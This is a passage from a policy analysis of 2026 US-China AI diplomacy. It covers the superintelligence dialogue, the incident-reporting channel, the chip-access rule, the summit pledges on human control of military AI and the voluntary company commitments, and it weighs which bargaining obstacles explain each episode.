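China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks made it easy to link it with tariffs and chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks, said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other and wanted the two sides to agree on common goals and threats.

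Trump then lowered expectations. The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. In his reported remarks, he did not call for slower development or a limit on compute.

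A White House fact sheet published late on 25 September announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue would meet again by November. The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

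The White House also said that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still used the ordinary Chinese term for AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The difference caused no delay, as one would expect when neither side loses much by letting the other keep its own term.

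The United States and China could find it harder to agree on which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A company would have to report a break-in that did no damage under Triolo's trigger, but might not under Chan's. Triolo's broader rule might burden American firms more because they run the most capable agents, although the US government would also learn more about Chinese accidents.

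### Bessent's speech and the chip-access rule

In a television interview in early November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed that China had no guardrails.

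*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what Bessent said in New York on 10 November about the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. His proposals would give each government information about the other's methods without limiting what either could build.

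Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and that the country was probably many years behind.

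The rule may strengthen Washington's bargaining position, as export controls can. However, no report of the Shenzhen summit three days later describes an American offer to relax the rule in return for a limit on training. The available evidence suggests that Washington was trying to keep its lead rather than negotiate restraint. The rule also gives China another reason to suspect, as it complained in Geneva, that American talk about AI risk is really about chips.

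### The Shenzhen meeting and its "minimum" guardrails

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account described no specific mechanism.

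Bessent reported the most definite result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two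 seconds counts as involved.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* carries both remarks, crediting Reuters. On 20 November he announced at the White House that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or application.

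The announcement was still a change from September, when Trump had wanted to leave the technology alone. It was so vague that each government could accept it while expecting its own version to be adopted. A ban on autonomous attacks, a duty to test models, or a cap on compute would each satisfy the phrase.

### Preparations for the Miami summit

Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reports before the summit focus on tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Those deadlines could encourage a deal on trade more than one on AI.

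Military talks between the US and China show how slowly even a narrow safety agreement can progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a planned memorandum on preventing accidents between the two armed forces. Officials were still working on it in November, partly because of disagreement within the US administration. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said Washington was not trying to strangle China and was open to some kind of deal, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

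### Global rules or a deal between two

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A day later he announced guardrails with China. The two positions are compatible if he objects less to bilateral rules than to multilateral ones. They also fit a preference for talks in which Washington has a veto.

China calls for the United Nations to have a central role but has also said it is willing to continue its dialogue with Washington. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China might win more votes at the UN, but so far it has not made a UN process a condition of bilateral talks. The disagreement over forums has therefore not stopped the two countries from meeting, though it might if they tried to turn a bilateral limit into a global treaty.

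There is less public evidence of China's position on slowing AI development. Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave the technology alone, but that is his account, not a Chinese statement. Xi's calls for human control could equally support a cap on training or better testing without a cap. His government has not publicly asked the United States to train smaller models.

Other states want some influence over the rules. China and the Netherlands said in November that they supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and an appropriate role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* (2026). China's support has limits, since both it and the United States had stayed out of an international pledge on military AI in February. The Netherlands has some leverage because it is home to ASML, whose newest chip-making machines cannot go to China under American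 restrictions.

These states will probably have little chance to press for AI limits at the G20. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that Washington had cut back the agenda. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the US presidency has reduced 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI innovation one of three main themes. NDTV Profit expects India to support growth and technology while defending the interests of developing countries. Poorer states may also find it harder to gain from American AI. Trump said in November that he would penalise US companies that tried to build data centres abroad. Such penalties would remove one of the benefits that Plan A offers states without frontier firms.

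### What the firms offered one another

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

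The replies were most favourable to the proposals that demanded the least. A firm can admit evaluators and still train models of any size, and it need not trust a rival to do the same. But to coordinate their pace, firms would have to agree on a common limit, which could favour whoever had the most chips or the best algorithms, and antitrust law might forbid the deal. Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything.

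Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to the Indian news service ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A joint limit adds little if firms already slow down when they see a danger, but a firm deciding alone has no reason to count the risk that its speed creates for everyone else. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in November. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

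On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms do not limit training compute. All six companies could sign because each could meet the terms without giving up a planned model. The accord may make it easier to check whether companies comply with a later limit on compute, if the auditors gain real access to training records.

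### Which obstacle fits each episode

The table gives a judgement on each episode and the best evidence against it.

| Episode | Most likely obstacle | Evidence for another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | China saw little gain from limits | It objected to who already bore them |
| Lima statement, 2024 | None serious enough to prevent it | Nobody had to accept inspections |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | None to creating it; its terms are unsettled | Secrecy may discourage full reports |
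| Chip-access rule, November 2026 | Washington preferred keeping its lead to a shared limit | It could become a concession in later talks |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Too vague to say | Trump's refusal to come second is a demand about terms |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Firms and states doubt that others would comply | Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown |

### Do the parties see a gain from limits?

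American behaviour fits this explanation best. Bessent said after Shenzhen that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this does not see the race as a bad outcome that an agreement would prevent.

In the running example, the leader's choice depends on how much it believes racing is worth. A freeze gives the leader 4 and equal ceilings give it 2. If it values racing at 4.5, it will accept neither. If it values racing at 3, it will accept a freeze but not equal ceilings. It prefers both rules to no agreement only if it values racing below 2.

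Talks can also fail because both sides are too optimistic about racing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Suppose the leader values racing at 3.5 and the follower at 3. An agreement would have to give them at least 6.5 in total, but no mixture of the two rules provides more than 6, so the talks would fail even with perfect inspections and no stubbornness on either side. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

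China's position is harder to explain this way. A cap on the largest training runs would probably restrict American firms first, because Chinese firms have less money and fewer advanced chips. Scott Kennedy, another analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. If he is right, China should welcome a cap on frontier training. It has not asked for one, which suggests that it also wants to reach the frontier, doubts that the United States would comply, or expects a cap to become permanent before it has caught up.

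### Does fear of cheating hold them back?

There is plenty of distrust. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, but did not say that Beijing had approved it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described an American suspicion that China's focus on applications might be cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The doubts Hsiao reported about a verifiable limit with China also suggest distrust.

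Yet the two governments have not argued in public over inspectors, chip counts or training records, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over nuclear inspections. This could mean that cheating is not the main obstacle, or that fear of cheating may have kept such talks from starting, which would skew the evidence in the way Fearon warned about. The military understanding is a poor test because it has no monitoring. Either the presidents trust each other on this point or they do not expect the promise to constrain them much.

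### Are they already fighting over terms?

Trump's condition is that the United States must not fall behind, while China demands a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality and complains about export controls. These positions resemble the dispute between a freeze and equal ceilings. If this reading is right, each side is holding out now to avoid starting formal talks from a weak position.

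The resemblance is suggestive but incomplete. Neither government has published a compute threshold, a chip quota or a method of counting, so neither has named terms for the other to accept. No memo like Dulles's of 1955 has emerged from Washington or Beijing either, although such private memos would not be public yet.

Domestic politics could make the terms public. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If the Democrats, who won the midterms, adopted her view, American negotiators would face pressure to specify a limit. Trump's cabinet is also divided over chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling them to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

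### Agencies that cannot yet negotiate

Asia Society offers a different explanation, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the authority to regulate them. In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose agreements with laboratories are voluntary. The White House forced out CAISI's new head four days after he started in April 2026. In June, an executive order created a voluntary, classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. China has no evaluator with clear authority either.

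If neither side has an office that can define a dangerous model, the presidents can agree on guardrails but their staff cannot draft them. This explains why summits have set up channels for talks that have had little substance. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and lead to a mix of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures.

A lack of institutions may slow a joint limit on training, but it explains less about the chip-access rule. The Commerce Department already has the staff and legal powers to restrict chips, and it used them days before a summit. The United States has therefore been able to limit China's compute on its own. Political priorities seem to matter at least as much as institutions.

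### Talks that have not reached the choice of rules

Experts who spoke to VOA before Shenzhen did not expect negotiations on comprehensive AI governance. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks. His view fits the public record better than the idea of a deadlock over compute rules, since neither country appears to have proposed a freeze or equal ceilings to the other.

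Washington and Beijing may therefore still have the bargaining problem ahead of them. Serious bargaining would begin once both governments thought that some limit was better than racing and that inspectors could check it. The first sign might be a technical dispute, such as whether to count rented chips in a third country as American, Chinese or the host's. Since the rule of 16 November, the two governments already have reasons to give different answers.
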